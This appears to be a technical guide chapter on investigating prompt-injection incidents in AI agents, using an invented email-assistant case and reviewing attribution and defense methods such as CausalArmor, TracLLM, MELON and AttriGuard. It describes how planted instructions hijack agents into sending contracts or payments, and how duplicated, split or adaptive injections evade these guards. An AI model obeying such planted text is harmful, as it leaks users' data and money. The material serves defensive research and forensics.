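Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms instead. A less negative logarithm means a more likely call.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a guard against injection on this measurement. For a recorded action Y, a context C and a span X, the score is

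score(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. Dividing by length makes long and short calls comparable. A positive score means that the span made the action more likely.

Whenever the agent proposes an action with serious side effects, such as sending or writing something, CausalArmor scores the user's request U and every untrusted span S. It flags S if

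score(S) > score(U) − τ

where τ is a margin that the operator chooses. At τ = 0, the rule flags any span with more influence than the user's request. A larger margin flags more spans, and a large enough one flags them all. A second model then rewrites the flagged spans to strip out instructions, and the agent chooses its action again.

The rule is based on a pattern in AgentDojo runs. In harmless runs, the user's request was usually the main support for a consequential action. In successful injections, the request's score fell sharply and one outside span's score rose sharply.

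An investigator has to change two of the guard's settings. CausalArmor treats each tool result as one span, but in the running case a single result contains all four emails, so the investigator has to split it. CausalArmor also never scores the operator's standing instructions, because it treats them as trusted, but they are one of the possible explanations for the send, so they need a score too.

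### The running case in numbers

Suppose the call that sent the contract is 40 tokens long and the assistant wrote no reasoning before it. These log-probabilities are invented:

| Context | Log-probability of the send | Score of the missing span |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −12 | |
| Without the user's request | −18 | (−12 + 18) / 40 = 0.15 |
| Without E3 | −72 | (−12 + 72) / 40 = 1.5 |

E3's score is ten times the request's, so the rule flags it at τ = 0. With the full context, the average log-probability per token is −0.3, or a typical token probability of about 74 percent. Without E3, it is −1.8, or about 17 percent.

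Much of the very high score of 1.5 may come from the outside address. Without E3, the assistant cannot know that address, so the recorded call would be very unlikely even if the assistant had already decided to send the contract to somebody. The investigator can check this by scoring parts of the call separately. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution for any chosen stretch of a model's output, given the output before it.

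Suppose that removing E3 lowers the log-probability of the address by 49 points, of the choice of the sending tool by 8, and of everything else by 3. The 49-point drop mostly repeats what a text search would show, that the address came from E3. The 8-point drop is more informative, because it means the assistant was about 3,000 times (e⁸) less likely to choose the sending tool without E3. The email therefore influenced the decision to send a message as well as its destination. If the choice of tool had barely changed, E3 would have supplied an address for a message that something else had prompted, and the operator's instructions would be the next place to look.

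Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Similarly, if the mail tool reports four unread messages and the edited context contains three, the model may react to the mismatch. Replacing E3 with a dull email of about the same length, instead of deleting it, is a useful check.

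### Two emails with the same instruction

Suppose the attacker also put the same instruction and address in E2. If the investigator removes either email, the other still contains the instruction to send the contract, and the log-probability falls only to −14. Each email scores (−12 + 14) / 40 = 0.05, which is below the request's 0.15. The rule therefore flags neither, although removing both would lower the log-probability to −72.

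A margin above 0.10 would catch both emails, but one above 0.15 would also flag emails that had no effect on the send. In a real case, the investigator wouldn't know in advance that the useful range was so narrow.

An attacker could instead split the instruction, so that E2 gives an address for "audit submissions" and E3 asks the agent to send the contract to the audit submissions address. Leave-one-out attribution handles this case more easily, because removing either email makes the agent unlikely to send the contract.

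| Emails removed | Same instruction in both | Instruction split between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −12 |
| E2 | −14 | −72 |
| E3 | −14 | −72 |
| Both | −72 | −72 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The scores are not shares of the responsibility, because they don't add up to the effect of removing both emails, which is 1.5 in each case. They add up to 3.0 in the split case and 0.1 in the duplicated case.

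Kim and colleagues argue that splitting an attack rarely defeats their guard, because some piece of text usually has to turn the earlier preparation into an order to act. The multi-turn attacks they examined in AgentDojo fit this pattern. They accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence so thinly that no span stands out, and leave tests on groups of spans to future work. Duplication is easier, since the attacker only has to paste the same text twice.

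### Testing combinations

The direct remedy is to remove groups of spans, which takes a separate pass through the model for each group. Four emails form a manageable 15 possible groups, including six pairs, but 20 spans form more than a million, including 190 pairs.

One way to save computation is to start with large blocks and subdivide only the influential ones. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) does this with paragraphs and sentences. In its question-answering test, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' individual scores. The duplicated emails would not fit that pattern, since removing both has 15 times the effect that their separate scores suggest. If both copies were in the same block, the first step would still work well, because removing the block would remove both. But each copy would seem unimportant again once the investigator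 subdivided the block and tested them separately, and the same problem would arise if they were in different blocks from the start.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, handle duplicates by averaging a span's effect over all the combinations in which it could appear. If there are n spans and v(R) is the log-probability of the action when only the spans in R are present, the value of span i is

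φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(R with i) − v(R)]

where the sum runs over every group R that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of possible orderings in which exactly the spans in R come before i. So the formula amounts to adding the spans one at a time, recording how much the log-probability rises when i arrives, and averaging over every order.

E1 and E4 have no effect in the running case, so only the order of E2 and E3 matters. In the duplicated version, adding E3 first raises the log-probability from −72 to −14, a gain of 58. Adding it second gains only 2. The average is 30, or 0.75 per token. E2 gets the same value, so the two sum to the full gain of 1.5 per token.

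In the split version, E3 contributes nothing if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, which also averages 30. The Shapley value is therefore 0.75 per token whether the emails were interchangeable or both essential. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to go back to the individual removals. The difference can matter for the repair, since deleting one email would stop the split attack but not the duplicated one.

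Exact Shapley values need every combination, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of orders.

### ContextCite's fitted model

ContextCite estimates the spans' effects statistically. It alters the context many times, keeping or dropping each span at random with equal probability, and measures how likely the original output is under each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output's log-odds based on which spans are present. (Log-odds are almost the same as log-probabilities when the output is very unlikely.) The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few spans matter. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

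That assumption reduces the number of altered contexts needed. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out attribution would have needed 98.

In small tests on successful injections, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 attacks that used computer-optimized strings. One miss was an attack that changed only a detail of the answer, so most of the output still came from the legitimate text.

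Another miss was arguably a correct attribution. The model refused to summarize an encyclopedia article about a lake town, as the attacker wanted, but ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. Without the planted text, the model still refused. An investigator needs a method that can distinguish an action caused by an injection from one that only matches what the attacker wanted.

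The linear model handles duplicates poorly. When fitted to the four combinations of E2 and E3 without the LASSO penalty, it gives each email a weight of 30, the same as the Shapley calculation. But it predicts −28 when one copy is present, while the actual value is −14. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few of the altered contexts out of the fitting and using them to check the model's predictions, which would reveal the error here.

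### Searching a long context with TracLLM

A mailbox with four emails is quick to search, but an agent that has read several long documents may have hundreds of passages in its context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster way to search them.

The investigator chooses K, the number of suspect passages to report. TracLLM divides the context into slightly more than K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it would start with eight groups of 25, keep five, split them into ten groups of 12 or 13, and score single passages in the sixth round.

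The score combines three measurements: the effect of removing the group, the probability of the output when the group is the only outside text, and a modified Shapley value that averages only the largest 20 percent of the group's gains. A plain average would dilute the score of a passage that matters only alongside another, because adding that passage produces no gain in many of the orders in which groups can be added.

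Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, cut into 100-word passages. They planted five copies of an instruction telling the model to give a particular wrong answer, each at a random position, and had each method select five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that the method selected. The ranges cover three datasets, and the times are per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

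| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 |
| ContextCite, 500 altered contexts | 0.72–0.90 | 0.60–0.70 | 362–648 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.93–0.98 | 0.77–0.82 | 1,703–4,280 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |

The first row confirms that leave-one-out attribution works very poorly when the planted passage is duplicated. More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that giving the model one passage at a time worked as well as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time. This method works when each copy can produce the wrong answer on its own. When Wang and colleagues split the instruction between two texts, it found only 14 percent of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95 percent. An investigator could reasonably start with the faster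 test, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that there was no injection.

With only one planted instruction, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.24. Precision was low mostly because TracLLM was set to return five passages when only one or two contained planted text. It always returns K passages, even if none of them caused the output. It also leaves the user's instruction in place throughout, so it compares outside passages only with each other, not with the request. Before using it, an investigator should measure how likely the send is with no outside text at all. If the user's request and the operator's instructions are enough to make the send likely, a high TracLLM ranking is much weaker evidence that a passage caused it.

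Removing the named passages gives a further check. With three copies planted, removal cut the attack success rate from 77–96 percent to 0–3 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the search if the output persists after the removal. With ten copies and K = 5, the repeated search took 2.11 rounds on average.

Most of these tests involved answers to questions. The closest to a tool-using agent was a healthcare agent with 50 past experiences in its context, three of them planted. TracLLM selected five suspects each time, and these included at least 98 percent of the planted experiences. Removing the suspects cut the attacks' success rate from between 74 and 93 percent to at most 7 percent.

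Asking a model to cite the passages behind an answer is much quicker, but an attacker can interfere with it. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for the same injections, its precision was between 0.63 and 0.83. Precision fell to between 0.44 and 0.57 when the attacker added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage."

### Influence carried by earlier reasoning

An injection can keep working after the planted text is removed, because the agent's own notes may repeat it. Kim and colleagues describe a banking agent whose user asks it to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions. The file announces a rent increase, but it also contains a planted notice claiming that the file is in "preview mode" and that the agent must make a payment to unlock the rest.

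In one version of the run, the guard cleaned the file but left the agent's reasoning unchanged. The agent had already written that it needed to make the payment, and it looked up an account number that the notice had asked for, then sent the money. In another version, the guard also replaced the agent's reasoning after the injection point with a placeholder, and the agent went back to dealing with the rent.

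CausalArmor normally masks reasoning in this way. Across the models and attacks Kim and colleagues tested, the average attack success rate was 0.29 percent with masking and 1.75 percent without it. Both rates are low, but the attacks succeeded only about 11 percent of the time with no defense. Taken at face value, these figures mean that leaving the reasoning in the context allowed an additional one in seven or so of the attacks that would have worked with no defense.

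Reasoning left in the context from earlier steps can hide the cause of an action. Suppose the assistant had earlier written, "The compliance notice requires the current contract, so I will email it," followed by the outside address. If E3 is deleted but this note remains, the log-probability of the send might fall only from −12 to −16. E3 would then score 0.10, less than the user's request, and seem unimportant.

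The investigator can correct for this by removing the note from both sides of the comparison. If the log-probability is −20 with only the note removed and −72 with both the note and E3 removed, E3's score is (−20 + 72) / 40 = 1.3. The investigator also needs to rescore the request with the note removed from both sides. When the reasoning belongs to the same step as the call, the investigator can score the two together as one output, as Kim and colleagues do. A sentence about a compliance notice is very unlikely when the context contains no such notice, so E3's influence appears in the probability of that sentence.

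Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a harmless version of the problem, in which a model reads a person's year of birth, repeats it, and then states the person's age. ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model calculated it from its own previous sentence.

Earlier tool calls can also preserve the influence of deleted text. If E3 had led the assistant to fetch the contract in a separate step, the contract would remain in the context after the investigator deleted E3, and it would make sending a contract more likely. In a long attack, it may be hard to decide which later steps to remove.

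### Blocked attacks as a measure of attribution

CausalArmor sharply reduced successful attacks in DoomArena, a test in which an attacking model reads the conversation between a customer and a retail agent and plants instructions tailored to it in the product catalog. With Gemini-3-Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded 88.87 percent of the time without a defense and 3.65 percent of the time with CausalArmor.

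This is good evidence that the guard works, but only indirect evidence that it identifies the right text. If CausalArmor flagged and cleaned every span in the context, the attack would fail and the result would count as a success. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the flagged span contained the injection, or how often it was the only span flagged.

Attacks can also be blocked without attribution. PiGuard, a classifier that looks for suspicious text without considering what caused the action, reduced attack success to 5.57 percent in the same test, but it interfered with ordinary work much more than CausalArmor did. In runs without an attack, the agent completed 55.13 percent of its tasks with PiGuard, 70.96 percent with CausalArmor and 73.57 percent with no defense. CausalArmor therefore seems fairly selective, as one would expect if its scores usually identify the true source of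 the action. However, an investigator explaining a single incident needs to know how often the top-ranked span is the true source. ContextCite and TracLLM report such figures, mostly for question answering, but CausalArmor does not.

### High scores without an injection

A span of the context can score higher than the user's request just because it contains something the agent needs. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user includes Alice's account number, and in the other the agent gets it from a banking tool. The user has authorized the same transfer in both.

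They built 24 such pairs and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's method, since the original code was not available. Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. For comparison, they also changed the action itself, for instance by sending the money to someone else. These unauthorized actions looked more like attacks overall than the authorized ones, but on average the harmless change of source moved the score further than the change in authorization did. Any threshold that flagged none of the authorized actions missed most of the unauthorized ones.

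The same pattern appeared in benchmark tasks with no attack. The user's request scored higher than the tool outputs in 75 percent of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7 percent of those where a tool had supplied it. The percentages are rough because there were only 29 decisions, but the gap is large.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats CausalArmor's flag as a verdict. If the user in the running case had written "send the contract to our auditor," and the auditor's address had come from E3, E3 might still have scored far above the request. Scoring the parts of the call separately would show whether E3 did more than fill in the address, but not what the user had delegated to it.

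The operator's instructions can also contribute to an action. Suppose they include a line telling the assistant to give auditors any documents they request, and removing that line lowers the log-probability of the send from −12 to −48. The line scores 0.9, well above the user's 0.15, and E3 still scores 1.5. The line and E3 both contributed, but CausalArmor's comparison would have missed the line's contribution.

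### Using another model's probabilities

All of these scores require the probability of an output that the model has already written, which many companies do not provide. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of the Claude and GPT-5 families get no log-probabilities. The usual solution is to have a smaller *proxy model* score the call that the agent's model made. CausalArmor uses Gemma-3-12B, partly because it is cheaper to run.

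Kim and colleagues cite AttriBoT to justify using Gemma in place of Claude. In that paper, Liu and colleagues compared leave-one-out scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from smaller Llama models. The correlation was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. But the models came from the same family, with similar designs and training, and the task was answering questions from supplied documents. The results don't establish that Gemma can stand in for Claude when the output is a tool call.

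Chlenski and colleagues tested transfer between model families and got much less encouraging results. They removed sentences one at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and compared the effects across eleven models. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.404, ranging from 0.031 to 0.555. An r² is the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. AttriBoT's best correlation, squared for comparison, is about 0.88. The models agreed more closely on the answers themselves, with a median r² of 0.669, so a proxy can give the same answer as the agent's model while relying on different sentences.

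These figures cover every sentence, but an investigator mostly cares about the few with a large effect. In Liu and colleagues' test, the ten spans that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85 percent of those with exceptionally large scores in the 70-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues also tried proxies from three model families with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. But this test, too, measured blocked attacks and did not compare the proxies' scores with Gemini's own.

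A proxy would probably detect a gap as wide as 1.5 versus 0.15, but a gap of 0.25 versus 0.15 could easily be an artifact of the proxy. Agreement among proxies from several model families would strengthen a finding. A low score from a proxy is harder to interpret, because some attacks use strings optimized for a particular model, and the same string might have little effect on another model.

Wang and colleagues show that an investigator can also work without probabilities, by rerunning the original model with some passages removed and measuring how closely the new answer matches the old one. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, applies a similar idea to tool calls in its reruns.

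## Running the agent again with the context changed

In a *counterfactual rerun*, the investigator goes back to the moment before the call, changes one part of the context and runs the agent again from there. The agent can then act differently than it did in the recorded run, whereas a leave-one-out score only measures how likely the recorded call is in the altered context. In the running case, the assistant might email the contract again, go straight to the drafts, or stop and ask the user a question.

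A rerun also shows what the agent does instead. If the assistant is rerun without E3 and emails the contract to the company's regular auditor, E3 probably supplied only the destination. Reruns use the agent's own model, so the investigator doesn't need the model's probabilities or a proxy model. However, each rerun gives only a yes or no on whether the agent repeats the action, so estimating a rate takes many reruns.

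### Restoring the moment before the call

The comparison is fair only if the changed text is the only difference between the runs. Jia and colleagues restart their agents by replaying the recorded tool calls inside the AgentDojo simulator, then check that the rebuilt prompt matches the logged one byte for byte. A real mailbox will have changed since the incident, so the investigator has to give the assistant the saved tool outputs rather than live access. To test a single call, the investigator only needs to see whether the assistant proposes it, and should not let the assistant send the contract again.

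A saved state may be incomplete even if it looks identical to the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved states did not include the position of the random-number generator, and when that was also restored, every copy matched the original run.

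Reruns that agree with each other may still not reproduce the incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's action on something in its history should change only that thing, run an unedited control alongside, and report how closely the control matches the original run. They found no published method that reports this figure.

An investigator often can't reproduce a run exactly on a hosted model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because how the provider groups requests affects the rounding in the model's arithmetic. The investigator then has to compare two sets of reruns, one with the context unchanged and one with it edited.

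Adding a placebo helps. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose failed agent runs, resets the environment to just before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and replays the rest several times. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), it compares these replays with paired replays that repeat the original action. In the running case, rewording E4, the lunch invitation, in the same way as E3 would be a good placebo. If that also stops the assistant from sending the contract, the rewording itself is disrupting the run.

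Rerunning the model also cannot reveal a fault that arises after the model chooses an action. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands from real coding sessions. In one widely used agent, the surrounding software altered 12 percent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program. Judges who read only the transcripts blamed the model for 95.1 percent of the failures, although the software had caused more than half. Yang and colleagues confirm such a fault by replaying the recorded run with only the faulty step repaired. Before rerunning anything, an investigator should therefore compare the call the agent wrote with the one the mail server received.

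### Choosing where to restart

In the running example, the assistant read four emails and then sent the contract, so the only sensible place to restart is just before the send. A longer run has several possible restart points, and the harmful step may come after the step that determined it.

Shah reruns the agent from each step in turn, keeping everything before that step fixed and changing nothing else. Suppose the assistant fetched the contract in one step and sent it in the next. It sends the contract in 14 of 20 reruns from just before the fetch, and in all 20 from just after it. Choosing again at the fetch step could therefore still have prevented the send, but choosing again after the fetch made no difference.

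Shah calls this the point of commitment and defines it as the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than sampling error. The definition uses the latest step because an agent rerun from an early step also redoes every later choice, so an irrelevant first step can seem influential when a later one determined the outcome. Shah tested the rule only on small artificial models with a known cause, where it found the right step.

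An investigator can also restart the agent partway through its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on banking tasks where the outcome varied between runs. The first 30 percent of the reasoning accounted for 36 percent of the variation that remained after the agent had read the injection, and the first 70 percent accounted for 62 percent. Reruns that keep half of the recorded reasoning therefore stay closer to what happened in the incident. But E3 may already have influenced that half, so reruns meant to test E3 should start before the reasoning begins.

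### MELON: hiding the user's request

MELON, a defense against injection, reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and checks whether the action still appears. Another defense, AttriGuard, keeps the request but weakens the outside content, then checks whether the action disappears.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends very little on its user's request. MELON replaces the request with a neutral one, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It gives the model everything the tools have returned so far. If the original run proposes a call that closely resembles one from the run with the neutral request, MELON reports an attack. It compares numerical representations of the two calls, and for emails it considers the recipient but not the message.

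The two runs may reach the planted task at different times, because the original agent often does some of the user's work first. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call from the masked runs and compares new calls with the whole list.

With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 16.06 to 0.24 percent. It also raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks rather than errors. For attribution, MELON correctly detected that the outside text determined the action, but the user had delegated the choice of action to that text.

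Another problem with the neutral prompt is that it invites the model to carry out any instructions it finds. If the assistant sends the contract under this prompt, the result shows that E3 can cause the send in a model told to obey, but not that E3 caused it in the original run, where the assistant had a different request. An investigator would learn more from a neutral prompt that asks only for a summary.

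A negative result can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73 percent of them, the attacker's goal needed only text, such as a recommendation to buy something, which MELON misses because it compares only tool calls. In another 15 percent, the agent already had some of the information the planted task required in the original run but looked it up again in the masked run, so the tool calls differed. In the rest, the agent invented information or called tools that did not exist.

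### AttriGuard: weakening the outside content

AttriGuard (He et al.) tests each tool call before it runs. It gives the same model a copy of the context in which only the tool outputs change, while the user's task and the agent's past actions stay word for word. The past actions stay fixed because two runs that each choose their own actions diverge. After ten steps, a call missing from the second run might mean only that the agent had done the same work in a different order.

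Holding past actions fixed works better for a guard than for an investigator. A guard blocks the first bad call, which keeps most of the harmful effects out of the later history. In an incident log, the bad calls were not blocked, so their results remain in the context for later calls. To measure E3's whole effect, the investigator has to restart the agent from a point before the first call that the user's request does not explain.

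A language model rewrites the tool outputs in up to three steps:

1. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences. A data record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
2. It turns commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. It weakens reasons that make an action seem necessary. "Payment to A is required to complete this task" becomes a statement that the text claims the payment is relevant.

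The aim is to keep the information in the text and remove its power to direct the agent. He and colleagues define what they are trying to measure as the *control effect* of the tool outputs on a call *c* at step *t*:

CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁰(c)

Here p_t(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call in its actual context, and p_t⁰(c) is the same probability in an ideal version of that context, where tool outputs still give the agent information but no longer direct its actions. A small control effect suggests that the user's task supports the call, and a large one suggests that the outside content caused it. The formula resembles a leave-one-out score, except that the outside content stays in the context in a weaker form.

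AttriGuard reruns the agent once to check whether an equivalent call survives the rewriting, and does not compute this number. A call fails if the rerun contains no call to the same function, and survives if the function and all its arguments match. If the function matches but not all the arguments do, a second language model decides whether the call survives, based on the user's task and the calls from the rerun.

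An investigator who borrows the rewriting and the survival test should use both with care. The full instructions for the third rewriting step tell the model to delete whatever the text presents as a requirement, as well as to weaken reasons. In one example, the rewrite removes a link that was supposed to be sent to someone. If the rewrite removed the address from E3 in the same way, the assistant could not repeat the recorded send, and its failure would not be evidence about E3's directive force. The investigator should check that the rewritten email still contains the address.

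In the survival test, the second model may let a call through because it is a logical step toward the user's task, even if the rerun took a different step. This reduces false alarms when the test is used as a guard, but it conflates whether the call recurred with whether the user would have wanted it. An investigator should count only recurrences and judge permission separately.

### The running case in reruns

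Suppose the investigator decides in advance to count any call that sends the client contract to the address in E3, whatever the subject line. The neutralized version of E3 describes a notice that mentions an audit, the current contract and that address. These counts are invented.

| Context | Reruns in which the assistant sends the contract |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 of 20 |
| E3's request neutralized | 0 of 20 |
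| User's request hidden | 13 of 20 |

With nothing changed, the assistant fails to send the contract in six of 20 reruns. A single rerun in which E3 is neutralized and the assistant doesn't send the contract would therefore prove little.

Even if none of 20 reruns with E3 neutralized produces a send, the true send rate could still be as high as about 14 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no sends in 20 reruns is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.14. After one rerun without a send, the same bound is 95 percent. It takes 59 reruns without a send to bring it below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. A guard has to act within seconds and doesn't have time for this many reruns, but an investigator usually does.

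The difference between the first two rows is still far too large to be luck. If neutralizing E3 had no effect, the 14 sends would be scattered at random across the 40 reruns, and the chance of all 14 falling in the unchanged group would be about 1 in 600,000.

If we take the 70 percent rate at face value, the control effect of E3's request is at least log(0.70 / 0.14), or about 1.6. Assuming the request never deters the assistant from sending, at most 14 of every 70 sends, or one in five, would have happened without it. So there is at least an 80 percent chance that the send in the log depended on the request.

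The third row shows that the assistant hardly needs the user's request to send the contract. The request may still have had some influence, because with 20 reruns in each group the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −24 to +34 percentage points. The row also doesn't show that E3 caused the sends, since the operator's instructions were still in the context and could have produced them. A fourth set of reruns with those instructions changed would test this. If the operator had told the assistant to comply with audit requests, E3's request could still be necessary for the send, but the assistant would have had permission to follow it.

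The number of reruns an investigator needs depends on the agent. Jia and colleagues found that differences between situations accounted for 91 percent of the variation in Qwen3-8B's outcomes when the model acted without written reasoning. With reasoning, the figure fell to 62 percent, which means that chance played a much larger part after the agent had read the injection. On three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, a majority vote required between 3 and 11 runs per task to have a 90 percent probability of giving the agent's usual response.

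### AttriGuard's results

He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed styles of attack, from crude orders to ignore earlier instructions to messages made to look as if they came from the user. With AttriGuard, the attack success rate was 0 percent in every combination, while some undefended models followed more than 75 percent of the injections in the Slack and travel tasks.

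These results came from using the first two rewriting steps. With only the first, 12.17 percent of attacks succeeded in a test on GPT-4.1-mini, so removing code-like formatting left the text with much of its ability to direct the agent. With two steps the rate was zero. Adding the third kept it there but lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 70.59 to 67.65 percent.

AttriGuard reduced most models' usefulness only slightly. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B on travel tasks, where the share of harmless tasks completed fell by about 20 percentage points. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each call has to pass its own rerun. If a legitimate call passes 98 percent of the time, all 18 will pass only about 70 percent of the time (0.98¹⁸). He et al. attribute the loss to Llama's unstable choices over long tasks, which made harmless calls look as if an injection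 had caused them. An investigator who relied on one rerun per call would make the same mistake.

On another test set, Agent Security Bench, between 17 and 52 percent of attacks still succeeded on average, depending on the model. He and colleagues explain that the benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. AttriGuard attributes such calls to the user, which would be correct. He and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attacks were of this kind.

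### AgentSentry: finding when control passed

Some planted text takes effect several steps after the agent reads it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, rerun the agent each time a tool returns something, without executing any of the calls it proposes. At each of these points they combine two versions of the request with two versions of the outside text:

| | Outside text unchanged | Planted instructions cut out |
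|---|---|---|
| User's request | The agent's actual situation | Does the proposed action survive? |
| Audit prompt | What would the text have the agent do? | Does that action disappear? |

The audit prompt replaces the user's request and instructs the model to look for passages meant to direct the agent, copy them, and name the action they would lead to. AgentSentry then removes those passages and keeps everything else.

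The top row gives the most useful comparison for an investigator. The user's request is present in both sets of reruns, and the difference is the share that propose the pending action with the text unchanged minus the share that do so with the passages cut. AgentSentry reports a takeover if this difference and the matching one in the bottom row are both above zero. It can also report one if the scores shift from the user's request toward the outside text over three successive steps, or if the agent proposes an action that it proposed earlier in response to the audit prompt.

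In one example, a user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains planted instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it. At the first two steps, the agent looks up a contact and creates the event. It makes the same calls when the planted instructions are removed, even though the audit prompt already brings out the attacker's goal at both steps. At the third step, the agent proposes to read the unread email, which it does not do when the instructions are removed. The agent was exposed to the injection from the start, but its actions began to depend on it only at the third step.

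An alarm does not always mean that the injection caused the pending call. In a hotel-booking example, AgentSentry reported a takeover while the agent was about to look up reviews in London. That lookup was part of the user's task, and the agent still chose it when the planted text was removed. The rule about trends raised the alarm because text that could have steered the agent had arrived. It is sensible for a guard to stop and clean up at that point, but an investigator would be wrong to blame the injection for the lookup.

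None of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on any of three models, so the true success rate for similar attacks is below about 0.4 percent. On average, agents completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's in 76.10 percent of attacked runs. AgentSentry intervened in two to five of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. It reran the agent only once per condition, at settings meant to remove randomness, so the zero success rate doesn't mean that a single rerun is reliable when the agent's choices vary.

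AttriGuard and MELON did much worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues than in their developers' own tests. AttriGuard let through between 1.54 and 7.26 percent of attacks on average and intervened in 21 to 26 percent of harmless tasks, while MELON intervened in 14 to 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues used different models and all 949 cases, whereas He and colleagues had removed the cases of pure delegation. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing rivals with their own system. The false alarms still matter for attribution because a harmless call can vanish from a rerun when the rewriting spoils information that the call needed. The placebo with E4 would catch this.

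AgentSentry was weaker on long tasks with delayed or scattered injections, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In half of these tasks, the agent sent its message to the right person but included material the user hadn't asked for, so the final call looked normal. Without a comparison of successive steps, the number of successful attacks in this half rose from 7 to 43 out of 48. An investigator who reran only the final call could easily find nothing wrong.

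### Attacks designed to defeat the rerun

Results against fixed attacks can greatly overstate how well a defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses with methods adjusted to each one. More than 90 percent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defenses. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

He and colleagues adapted one of these methods to test AttriGuard. A program keeps the most successful planted texts so far, a language model rewrites them, and the program tries the new versions on the agent. The language model is told how the defense works and which calls the defense blocked. This puts it in a much stronger position than most real attackers, who rarely see the user's task or the agent's responses. The test covered 61 AgentDojo cases, first with up to 200 attempts at each and then with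 up to 500. These are the success rates, in percent, with Gemini 2.5 as the agent. PromptArmor is a defense that uses a language model to strip instructions from outside text.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| PromptArmor | 0 | 29.51 | 31.15 |
| PIGuard | 4.92 | 52.46 | 57.38 |
| MELON | 0 | 81.97 | 90.16 |

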